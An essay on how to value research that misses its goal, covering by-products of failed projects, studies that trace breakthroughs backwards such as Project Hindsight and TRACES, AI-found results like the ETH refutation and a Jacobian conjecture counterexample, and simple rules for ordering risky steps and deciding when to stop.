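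Shimi applied this to several alignment agendas, including Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. He disagreed with the problem's constraints, how it was stated and every proposed solution, but he valued it because it pushed people either to solve it or to explain why they couldn't. He also argued that looking from any one angle yields less and less new evidence, so a field is better off with a variety of researchers than with ten copies of its best one.

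Shimi's historical examples are all ideas that succeeded, though, and he grants that most odd ideas will turn out to be garbage. People can usually tell only afterwards whether an idea was "in the right direction". To judge ideas in advance, Shimi borrows a question from the investor Paul Graham. When Graham hears a feeble-sounding idea for a company, he asks what great company it might be the start of, as a version of the BASIC programming language for a hobbyists' computer was the start of Microsoft. The question helps people who dismiss ideas too fast, but Graham also remarks on how often he finds an answer. If an ingenious person can find one for most ideas, including most of those that go nowhere, then finding one is very weak evidence that an idea will succeed.

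### Dafoe's two models of research

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts two models of how research is valuable. On the product model, research is worth funding for its written answers to specific questions. This suits vaccine research, where everyone can foresee how the final product will be used. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from the work's effects on researchers and their field. Researchers become more competent and gain authority and connections, and junior researchers get training and jobs. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from field-building.

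Dafoe mainly argues that nobody can write a usable plan many years in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have known, from espionage to the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed people with the technical brilliance of Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. Dafoe concludes that a field should have experts ready who have access to the people making the decisions.

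The analogy supports the need for experts better than it supports field-building research as the way to get them. Oppenheimer's authority on atomic weapons came from having built one, which is a very clear case of the product model, and the plan still failed. The 80% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, made by someone whose job was to build the field. Still, Dafoe doesn't use it to excuse poor work. He thinks the best way to build a field may be to insist on good research products, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify them to the public by their side benefits.

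### Could someone defend any failure this way?

Almost every project trains somebody and uncovers some difficulty. We would expect these by-products whether or not the work was worth doing, so a funder learns almost nothing from the fact that a failed project had them.

A defender of research that missed its solution should therefore name the by-product and the people who used it, or who plausibly will. They should show that it would not have appeared about as soon anyway, a point on which Kummer's case is weaker. They should also show that nobody could have produced it with fewer resources, which people often forget to check, and subtract any harm the research did, as with Langley and the War Department.

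Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of a solution worth $200 million, so the chance is worth $4 million. The project will also train twenty researchers, which the funder values at $8 million. The total is $12 million, which is $2 million more than the project costs. But if a fellowship scheme could train twenty equally good researchers for $3 million, the project's training saves the funder only $3 million. The funder should then value the project at $7 million, which is less than it costs. Fellowships alone would leave the funder $5 million ahead, compared with $2 million for the project.

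Training has trouble meeting this condition because funders can pay for it directly. The report that ended the first wave of machine translation research reflected a similar judgement when it recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science in its own right. New concepts meet the condition much more easily. Nobody could have commissioned ideal numbers, for example, because nobody knew to ask for them. Unfortunately, this means a funder can't check in advance for the by-products with the best claim to justify a failed project.

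A fellowship may well train people better if they seriously try to solve a real problem, as someone who shares Dafoe's view could argue. That is a reason to give trainees a real problem, but it doesn't show that this problem, at this price, was the right one.

It also helps if applicants say at the start what will be left over if the main bet fails, so that a funder can later check for it. Once a project has failed, its staff can search through everything that happened for something useful, just as a theorist can adjust a theory to fit data already seen. The same applies to newer hopes, such as the idea that AI researchers will one day complete an unfinished agenda.

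### When the value vanishes or turns negative

The most harmful by-product is probably a mistaken disproof. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he thought was a proof that no theory with "hidden variables", extra facts that fix the outcome of every measurement, could match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann pointed out a flaw in 1935, but few physicists noticed, and many still relied on the proof when David Bohm constructed such a theory in 1952. In the three-route example, a mistaken disproof of A does harm in the 30% of cases where A is the route that works.

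A by-product can also lose its value when an assumption fails, as happened to a large part of complexity theory in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Nobody could prove ETH, but if researchers found a reduction, a way to translate 3-SAT into another problem without making it much bigger, they could conclude that the other problem was hard too, provided that ETH was true.

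The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was false. OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent is roughly n log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for any positive constant c once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow lists some results that had depended on ETH, including that the obvious way to find k mutually connected points in a network of n points, which takes about nᵏ steps, is essentially the best possible. As he points out, such conclusions may still be true, but the refutation removes the reason for believing them.

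For some problems, the hardness claim is now false. Researchers already knew how to translate Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard network problems, efficiently into 3-SAT, so the faster algorithm works for both. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds no such translation for several related problems whose solutions must be connected, and their status is unknown.

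Many other results need only a small repair. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, a weaker assumption that the new algorithms do not contradict. For the problem of finding a closed tour through every point of a network drawn without crossings, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time could not grow more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis gives a slightly weaker limit, which rules out an exponent that grows as slowly as n^0.49, or n to any other fixed power below one half. Brunner and colleagues contrast these small repairs with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

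The repair fails where a result depended on a logarithmic factor. One such problem is to find k mutually connected points in a k × k grid, one from each row. ETH implied that the exponent in the running time had to grow as fast as k log k, but the older hypothesis allows an exponent proportional to k. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming the lost bound. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, instead recovers several bounds, some in slightly weaker form, from an assumption that was already standard in the field. Molter's approach seems safer for people who have just seen one assumption fail, because Szeider's assumption is tailored to the results it is supposed to save.

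The reductions have lasted better than the conclusions people drew from them. Ko's *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) proves, without assuming any conjecture, that one problem about updating data is hard, then uses existing reductions to extend the result to many others. The new bounds grow only like the square of a logarithm, whereas the conjectures implied bounds that grow like a power of n, but the new bounds hold even if the conjectures are false. Some reductions used to argue that problems were hard have also led to faster algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch discusses 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had shown that 15 to 20 other problems have algorithms substantially faster than n² steps if and only if 3SUM does, and they believed that none did.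 When Anthropic found a 3SUM algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps, the reductions gave faster algorithms for all the other problems too.

These results have held up as practical advice. Fortnow had defended the use of such assumptions ten years earlier, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He admitted that some might be false, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon, so they still showed which problems were extremely hard. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

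A theorem that a faster algorithm would refute a famous conjecture gives researchers a good reason to work on something else. In notes written about two years before the refutations, Gasarch gave as his first reason for believing each conjecture that lots of people had worked on the problem without finding a faster algorithm. To the extent that such theorems had put people off, this record of failure was weaker evidence than it looked, but nobody has measured how many people they put off.

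## What tracing past breakthroughs backwards shows

It is easy to find an example of research that proved useful for something its author was not aiming at, such as Kummer's ideal numbers. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to measure how common such cases are. They take a set of successes, trace each one back to the research it used, and count how much of that research was aimed at that success. Their estimates of the curiosity-driven share range from well under 1% to about 70%.

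These studies trace only the work that led to a breakthrough, so they can show that exploratory work contributed, but they leave out all the work that didn't. This omission matters more than the disagreement over percentages.

### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on scientific and technological research, and critics wanted to know what the money had bought. In July 1965 Harold Brown, the department's director of research and engineering, ordered a large study. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the study's final report.

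Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, among them the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer, two sea mines and a navigation satellite. In each, they looked for science or technology that the previous model had not used. They asked the designers where it came from, interviewed the people the designers named, and continued until they reached whoever had the original idea. They counted "events", each a fairly short period of work in which someone conceives an idea and first shows that it is feasible. The new howitzer needed only five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. Getting from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50.

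The teams documented 710 events and thought a fuller search would have found two to three times as many. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science was "directed", meaning it started from a problem somebody wanted solved. "Undirected" research, which starts from a phenomenon somebody wants to understand, accounted for 0.2%, or one or two events. Work on a particular weapon or weapon concept accounted for 61%.

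The counting was fairly repeatable. Two teams independently traced the Mark 46 torpedo. One documented almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's. They also agreed closely on who had paid for the research and who had done it. But both teams could have made the same error, and the team that traced Minuteman II noticed a likely one. Companies readily reported their contributions, while government laboratories had often changed staff and had less time and less reason to document a remote contribution. A method that relies on records and memories will therefore tend to miss the research furthest from the finished product.

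### The reply from the National Science Foundation

Hindsight's first results, published in 1966, were awkward for the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much of the basic research in universities. The foundation commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials then used in computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

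The investigators drew a historical chart for each innovation, showing the main research events that led to it. The charts contain about 340 events in total, and some go back to the 1850s. The one for ferrites begins with crystal chemistry, long before computer memory existed. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge without much regard to its use. About 20% were mission-oriented research, and the remaining 10% were development and application. Nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

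### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap between the studies' results comes from how far back each one goes. Suppose a device depends on ten findings, seven of them undirected and more than 25 years old, and three of them directed and recent. A study covering the past century would correctly report that 70% of the findings were undirected, while one covering only the past 18 years would correctly report that none were.

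Hindsight's teams generally traced research back only as far as 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Engineers began developing Bullpup, one of the missiles in the sample, in 1954. If nonmission research peaks 20 to 30 years before an innovation, the peak for Bullpup would fall between about 1924 and 1934, before even the 1935 limit.

Tracing research back over a long period also biases the results toward nonmission research. A study that goes back to the 1880s will find mostly nonmission research because governments and companies ran few research laboratories then. The nonmission share tends to rise with each decade the investigators add, and there is no obvious place to stop.

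Hindsight and TRACES also differ in their baselines. Hindsight counted only what a weapon had and its predecessor lacked. Both generations of missile depended on Newton's laws, so Hindsight did not count them. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering pointed out that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far outnumber the recent events. The innovations in TRACES were mostly new kinds of thing, with no predecessor to compare them with.

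The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight's teams found eight important events in the history of the transistor and classed all of them as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical applications in view. TRACES classified research by whether the work itself had a mission. A physicist at a telephone company who studies how electrons move through a solid could easily be "directed" in Hindsight and "nonmission" in TRACES.

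The choice of innovations pushed the results further apart. Hindsight studied weapons that did an existing job better, and much of that improvement comes from engineering. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so it is not very surprising that curiosity-driven research lies behind them. Five is also a very small sample. The hundreds of events behind the 70% all come from five histories that the investigators picked, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

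Both studies add up events, which gives the transistor's invention no more weight than an improvement to a mine. Hindsight's staff defended this by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's computer if the capacitors were large and leaky. The missile needed both parts, but necessary parts can differ greatly in how hard they are to replace. If ten laboratories could have made a better capacitor within a year and only one was close to a transistor, a funder would want to know that.

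The two studies contradict each other much less than their headline figures suggest. Hindsight's staff wrote that undirected research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and that their own results could not be used to judge its long-term value. They found that directed science took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while some undirected science took 20 or more. Their 0.2% figure is decent evidence that recent undirected research seldom contributes to the next model of a weapon, which matters to a funder who needs results within ten years. TRACES is decent evidence that some innovations needed old research that nobody had aimed at them, but it can't show that today's nonmission research will be as useful in 2050.

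### Comroe and Dripps on medicine

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, did the same for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), partly in response to Hindsight. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances of the previous 30 years or so in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. The list included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With a large panel of consultants, they worked out what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible, went through thousands of scientific articles, and selected 529 as key. They set no starting date, and some of the articles were more than a century old.

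Of the 529 articles, 217 (41%) reported work that was not clinically oriented when the scientists did it. Comroe and Dripps set a strict test for this, counting an article as clinically oriented if its author mentioned even a passing interest in a disease. They classed more of the articles, 62%, as basic research, because a scientist can study a basic mechanism with a disease in mind.

Comroe and Dripps said they hoped to put research policy on a scientific footing, and critics have judged their work by that standard. Richard Smith, in *Comroe and Dripps Revisited* (1987), objected that their definitions were loose and that their own views could have influenced which articles they called key. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason, in *Basic Research and Health* (2003), tried to repeat the study and concluded that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then applied a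 more mechanical method to the intensive care of newborn babies. Specialists named the main advances, and the investigators followed the references back through successive generations of papers, classifying each paper by the kind of journal it appeared in. By this measure, only between 2% and 21% of the research was basic.

That is far from 62%, but it doesn't clearly refute the figure. Newborn care is a different field, and it may owe less to basic science than heart surgery does. The journal is also a crude guide to the kind of research a paper reports, since a clinical journal can publish a paper on a basic mechanism. And a doctor writing about ventilators cites other doctors, but seldom the nineteenth-century chemist who worked out how gases dissolve, so tracing only a few generations of references may miss older work, much as a short time window would. The re-examination does show that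 the 62% depends heavily on choices that Comroe and Dripps made by hand. People still often cite their study to argue for funding basic biomedical research. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) defended it against a critic who had attacked it in a public debate.

### Following millions of citations

Investigators can now use citations to trace the links instead of choosing them by hand. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected 4.8 million US patents with 32 million journal articles. A patent that cites a paper is at distance 1 from it. A patent that cites that patent, but no paper, is at distance 2, and so on. They found that 61% of patents lead back to at least one paper, and 80% of papers with at least one citation lead forward to a patent. The typical distance was between two and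 four steps. Mathematics papers were among the furthest from patents and computer science papers among the closest.

This removes the suspicion that somebody picked the cases to suit a conclusion. It also treats remote research in the opposite way to Hindsight, counting a link even when it is four steps long. Including such distant links makes the 80% hard to interpret. If every document cites ten earlier ones, with no overlap, a patent reaches 10 documents in one step, 1,000 in three and 10,000 in four. With so many paths, a paper can be connected to a patent whose inventor would have done exactly the same thing without the paper. The distance is more informative than whether a link exists, because it at least separates a mathematics paper five steps away from a chemistry paper that the inventor read.

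Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat made a more important change in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting with the research. They examined 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007, whether or not anything came of them. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Most of the connection between grants and patents was therefore indirect, and an agency that judged its grants only by the patents they led to directly would miss it. The study also found that more basic grants were not systematically more or less likely to produce work that a patent cited.

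That last result fits neither side of the 1960s argument very well. It comes from one agency, whose basic research is mostly biology with some bearing on disease, so we can't infer much from it about pure mathematics. But it compares basic and applied grants from the same list, including unsuccessful ones, which none of the earlier studies could do.

### Why successes cannot give a rate of return

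A study that starts from successes estimates how likely a piece of research is to have been exploratory, given that somebody used it. A funder wants to know how likely a piece of research is to be used, given that it is exploratory. By Bayes' rule,

P(used | exploratory) = P(exploratory | used) × P(used) / P(exploratory).

Hindsight, TRACES, and the Comroe and Dripps study supply only the first term on the right, because the other two depend on all the research that led to no breakthrough.

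Suppose investigators trace some innovations back to 100 results, 70 from exploratory projects and 30 from targeted ones, each from a different project. If funders had paid for 7,000 exploratory projects and 1,000 targeted ones, the success rates would be 1% and 3%, and targeted work would look three times as good. If they had paid for 1,000 exploratory projects and 3,000 targeted ones, the rates would be 7% and 1%. The tracing result would be "70% exploratory" in both cases. Similarly, Hindsight's 0.2% of events could be a good return if the research behind them received only a tiny share of the money.

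The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that it had studied only successes and had no control group. It said failures were extremely difficult to define. Its best example was Navaho, a cruise missile that never entered service because ballistic missiles superseded it. The teams repeatedly traced technology in Minuteman, Polaris and nuclear submarines back to Navaho, whose program had funded early work on inertial navigation, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines. The Dart antitank missile never went into production either, but it needed a gyroscope at a fraction of the usual price, and Bullpup later used the one developed for it.

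These are good examples of what a failed project can leave behind, but they don't show how often that happens. The teams found Navaho because they started from weapons that drew on it. If ten other cancelled missiles had left nothing useful, tracing back from successful weapons would not have found them.

Hindsight made one comparison that took total research spending into account. Over the period it studied, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research, and industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The department directly funded 85% of the events, or 8.5% per billion dollars, against 2.5% for everyone else, so its money looks more than three times as productive. But weapons were the only products in the sample. Much of the other $6 billion presumably went into things the Defense Department had no reason to buy, so the comparison probably favors the department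 even though it includes spending on research that failed.

The staff also tried to value the research by working out what it would cost to do a new system's job with old equipment. Matching one modern naval radar, for instance, would have taken at least 40 radars of a Second World War design, 39 of them on separate ships. They proposed comparing such savings with the whole $10 billion, which rightly includes the cost of the failures. But no navy would have bought 39 ships to carry old radars, so most of the saving is money that nobody would have spent. According to the final report, the attempt to construct an index of value against cost did not succeed.

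Even an unbiased average would not show whether the result would have appeared soon anyway with someone else's funding, or what the next million dollars would achieve. The next million can achieve much less than the average if the best projects already have money.

### A study that could measure it

A better study would start with research projects when they are proposed. The investigators would record each project's cost and purpose from the proposal, since people tend to remember their aims differently once they know the outcome. They would follow every project for decades, including the ones that produced nothing. The people judging whether later work used a project's results would not know whether the project had been exploratory or targeted.

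It would also need a comparison group of similar proposals that were not funded, to show what happened without a grant. Li, Azoulay and Sampat's list of grants meets the first requirement but not this one. Studies that use lotteries, or compare proposals just above and below a funding cut-off, come closer but rarely run for long enough. If the useful lag is 20 to 30 years, a study that starts today will report in the 2050s. The practical alternative is to use old files. An agency that kept its proposals from the 1980s, including the rejected ones, already has much of the sample.

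For research on one hard goal, the equivalent is to sample problems instead of projects. An investigator could list problems that were open in, say, 1980, find out what each research group was trying, and see which problems were solved and by which approach. The sample would still include the problems that remain open, along with all the work on them.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Mathematicians publish their problems in advance and can often say exactly what a solution uses, so solutions that AI systems found in 2026 offer a new test of tracing breakthroughs backwards. One of them disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. Such a map takes a few numbers and computes equally many new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian measures how the map stretches volume near each point, and wherever the Jacobian isn't zero, the map can be undone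 locally. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces the question to the Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus in 1884. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it again in 1939.

On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. A short calculation confirms this, but finding the map by brute force looks hopeless, because the Jacobian of a map of this degree could have 1,299 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish.

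A day later Terence Tao explained where such a map could come from, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Take a linear expression L and a quadratic expression Q in two variables, and multiply them to get a cubic. Usually a cubic has three linear factors, as in

(z − w)(z − 2w)(z − 3w),

and any one of the three could have been L, with the other two making up Q. So three different pairs give the same cubic, and multiplication can't be undone. Locally it can. If someone changes the cubic very slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it is still clear which root belonged to L, provided that L and Q had no root in common.

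Tao ensures that L and Q share no root by setting their resultant to 1. The resultant is a number computed from their coefficients that is zero exactly when they share a root. Setting it to 1 also fixes how to divide a constant factor between L and Q. The pairs that satisfy this condition form a four-dimensional space. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic LQ reduces the space to three dimensions, and for the right choice of coefficient, polynomial formulas in three ordinary coordinates describe all of it. Writing the multiplication of L and Q in those coordinates gives the counterexample, apart from trivial changes of variable. Tao could verify the last step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

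The resultant and the symmetries that Tao uses were familiar to algebraists by the middle of the nineteenth century, before Kraus asked the question. Much work on the conjecture itself followed. In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that it would be enough to prove it for maps of degree three in every number of variables. In 1983 Tzuong-Tsieng Moh confirmed it for two-variable maps of degree up to 100. Neither result plays any part in Tao's explanation. An investigator who traced the counterexample back from that explanation, as TRACES would have done, would give nearly all the credit to old algebra that had nothing to do with the conjecture. One who started in 1945, as Hindsight did, would find almost nothing to count.

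Tao explained the map after it was found, so his explanation doesn't necessarily show how it was discovered. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map with a proof assistant, but this shows only that the map is correct. Fable presumably learned from the specialised papers as well as the textbooks. Those papers could have helped it avoid maps known to be invertible, even if the answer shows no sign of their influence. They also helped keep the problem famous, which may be why another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested it to Alpöge.

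In studies of human discoveries, too, what a result needs can differ from what its discoverer used. Hindsight's witnesses were recalling events from up to 20 years earlier, and lawyers and examiners add some of the citations in patents. With an AI system, the developers could at least train a copy without the papers on the Jacobian conjecture, give it the bare question and see whether it still finds a counterexample. Repeating this over many problems, including ones that the original system failed to solve, would measure how much the targeted work contributed. The experiment would be expensive, and would work much better for a specialised literature than for the underlying algebra, which is in so many textbooks that a model trained without them could hardly do mathematics at all.

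## Which uncertain step to try first and when to stop

A research team that can roughly estimate its chances of success can use simple rules to decide which part of its plan to try first and how long to go on without success. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, these rules are harder to use and some of their advice changes. Averages over past breakthroughs, even good ones, would not be enough to make either decision.

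### Putting the steps in order

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the task that gives the most information per unit of time. He used to start with the easy parts, as most people do. When he reached the hard part, he usually ran into an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the work he had finished. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because people call a task hard both when it will probably fail and when it is merely long. A tricky calculation that takes several days can wait if the researcher has done it many times before.

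Two steps are enough to make this precise. Suppose a project needs both steps, the team tries each of them once, and it gives up as soon as either fails. Step 1 costs c₁ months and succeeds with probability p₁. Step 2 costs c₂ months and succeeds with probability p₂, independently of step 1. If the team starts with step 1, it pays for step 2 only if step 1 works, so its expected cost is c₁ + p₁c₂. If it starts with step 2, the expected cost is c₂ + p₂c₁. Starting with step 1 is cheaper when

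c₁ + p₁c₂ < c₂ + p₂c₁,

which rearranges to

(1 − p₁) / c₁ > (1 − p₂) / c₂.

The team should start with the step that has the larger (1 − p)/c, the chance of failure divided by the cost. The order affects how much the team spends before finding out that the project has failed, but not whether the project succeeds or how much a success costs.

Suppose a project has two steps and stops if either fails. The core step takes 12 months and has a 30% chance of working, while the routine step takes 4 months and has a 90% chance. The project takes an average of 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 13.2 months if the core step comes first and 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8 months if the routine step does, so the core step should come first. But if the routine step takes only one month, starting with it brings the average to 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 months, against 12.3 for starting with the core step, because that month of work has a 10%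 chance of making the 12-month step unnecessary. The two orders take equally long when the routine step takes about 1.7 months, so "hardest part first" is often good advice but isn't a general rule.

The team doesn't need good estimates to use this. With a four-month routine step, the core step should come first whenever its chance of working is below 70%, so someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree to try it first. This helps in speculative research, where any figure for the decisive step is mostly a guess. Steinhardt admits that the numbers in his examples are made up, and in practice he sorts chances of success into a few rough buckets.

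The rule works for any number of independent steps. Swapping two neighbouring steps changes neither the time spent on the steps before them nor the chance of reaching the steps after, so the team can compare the two on their own and sort the whole list by (1 − p)/c. Steinhardt offered a second method because he thought a long list would require comparing every possible order. This method assumes that a task can fail at any moment, at a steady rate, and that the team notices at once. A task that takes c months and succeeds with probability p then fails at a rate of −ln(p)/c per month, and the team should start with the task that has the highest rate.

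The two methods usually agree, but when the routine step takes six weeks, the first method puts the routine step first and the second puts the core step first. A core step that is likely to fail will often fail early, so trying it may take much less than the full 12 months. Which method is right depends on whether the team would notice early that the core step was failing.

Both methods also assume that if one step fails, any work on the other is worthless. This often overstates the loss in research with several possible routes, because a dataset or test that a team builds for one route may also be useful for the next. The more reusable the routine work is, the less it matters if the team does it before the uncertain step.

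### Testing a step before carrying it out

A team can often do better than any ordering of the steps by first checking, with little effort, whether each one is feasible. Steinhardt calls this "de-risking". For example, if a project needs a large dataset that will take weeks to prepare, the team can download a few thousand examples and look at them by hand.

In the four-month example, suppose a two-month pilot study would detect half of the cases in which the core step is going to fail, and would never reject a core step that is going to work. The pilot would then end the project 35% of the time. The expected time would be 2 + 0.65 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 11 months, compared with 13.2 without the pilot, even though the pilot doesn't shorten any of the later work.

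Steinhardt suggests several ways to run such tests. Someone building a system with three parts can fake the one that is tedious to build, for instance by letting it look at the answers. If the system still does badly, the real part would not have made it work. A mathematician who plans to prove a theorem through an intermediate claim can look for a counterexample to that claim before trying to prove it.

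A failed attempt gives little information unless the team works out why it failed. If an approach has three interdependent steps and ten ways of doing each, there are 1,000 combinations, and one failure rules out only one of them. Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason. He had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks. He now tries early on to show that an idea can't work. When he is pessimistic about an idea but can't rule it out, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

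He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and then finished a project every four months, though he had also made other changes. This is one person's experience with projects that last months, and a pilot study is much harder to design when nobody can yet describe the decisive step.

### What a lack of success shows

Some steps never fail outright. A team works on a route for years, nothing comes of it, and nobody shows that it is hopeless. Let p be the chance at the start that the route is workable, and suppose that on a workable route success comes at a steady average rate λ. The chance that a workable route has produced nothing by time t is then exp(−λt), while an unworkable route is certain to have produced nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the route is workable after time t without success is

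p·exp(−λt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λt)).

Suppose a route has a 50% chance of being workable (p = 0.5), and a workable route takes two years on average to succeed (λ = 0.5 a year). The chance that the route is workable falls to 38% after one year without success, 27% after two and 12% after four. If a workable route takes ten years on average, the chance is still 40% after four years without success.

To decide when to stop, the team can compare the next short stretch of work with its cost. Let V be the value of a success, k the cost of a year's work and q the current chance that the route is workable. Successes are then arriving at an expected rate of λq a year, which is worth λqV. The team should continue while λqV is greater than k, and stop when q falls to

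q* = k / (λV).

It doesn't need to look further ahead, because q can only fall while nothing happens, so a route that isn't worth another month now won't become worth it through more waiting. Setting the formula for q equal to q* gives the stopping time:

T = (1/λ) × ln[ p(1 − q*) / ((1 − p)q*) ].

Suppose a success is worth $20 million and the team costs $1 million a year. With p and λ both 0.5, q* is 10% and the team should stop after about 4.4 years. Doubling the value of a success raises the limit only to 5.9 years. Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula. However, k should include the value of what the team could achieve on its next-best project, so the team should stop sooner if it has a good alternative.

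This partly answers Feyerabend's complaint that any time limit on a struggling research programme is arbitrary. Given those numbers, the right limit is 4.4 years. A team that follows it will still abandon one workable route in nine, and could avoid that loss only by never giving up on any route.

The limit depends heavily on λ, and a harder problem doesn't always justify a longer attempt. If a workable route takes six months on average, the team should give up after 1.8 years. If it takes four years, the team should give up after 5.5 years. If it takes ten, the route isn't worth starting.

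Usually nobody knows λ, and the effort a problem needs can be uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a workable route is equally likely to be fast, taking two years on average, or slow, taking twenty. After three years without success, there is still a 35% chance that the route is workable, but if it is, it is probably slow, and the expected rate of success has fallen to about 5% a year. With a $20 million prize, another year of work is then worth about $1 million, so a team spending $1 million a year should stop, even though the route still has about a one-in-three chance of being right. A team that knew the route would be fast if it worked would continue for more than a year longer, and by the time it stopped, it would think the route less than a third as likely to work.

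Fixed limits, such as the two weeks that some interpretability researchers allow for an open-ended exploration, are a crude version of the same rule. All versions of the rule are too strict when each year of gathering data or building instruments makes success more likely the next year. In that case λ rises over time, so a run of years without success is weaker evidence against the route. Most versions of the rule would have ended work on protein contact prediction too early.

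### Paying for an early stage to learn from it

A funder rarely has to commit to a whole project at once. The economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman showed in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981) that this can justify paying for the first stage of a project whose expected benefits are smaller than its costs.

*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, shows why with a two-stage example. To use simple numbers, suppose the first stage costs $1 million, the second costs $9 million, and the finished project will be worth $8 million on average. A funder that must commit to both stages should refuse, because it expects to lose $2 million. But suppose the first stage will reveal whether the finished project would be worth $14 million or $2 million, with equal odds. The funder can then pay for the first stage and continue only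 in the good case, where the second stage yields a gain of $5 million. Its expected gain is half of that $5 million, minus the $1 million for the first stage, or $1.5 million. Starting is the right decision even though half the time the funder will spend $1 million on a project it then cancels.

Roberts and Weitzman's full model has many small stages. The funder pays as it goes, collects a benefit only if it finishes, and can stop at any point. At each point it has an estimate μ of the final benefit, a standard deviation σ that measures how uncertain the estimate is, and an expected cost C of finishing. The model assumes that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should then continue as long as

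C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average value of Y in the cases where it is at least μ.

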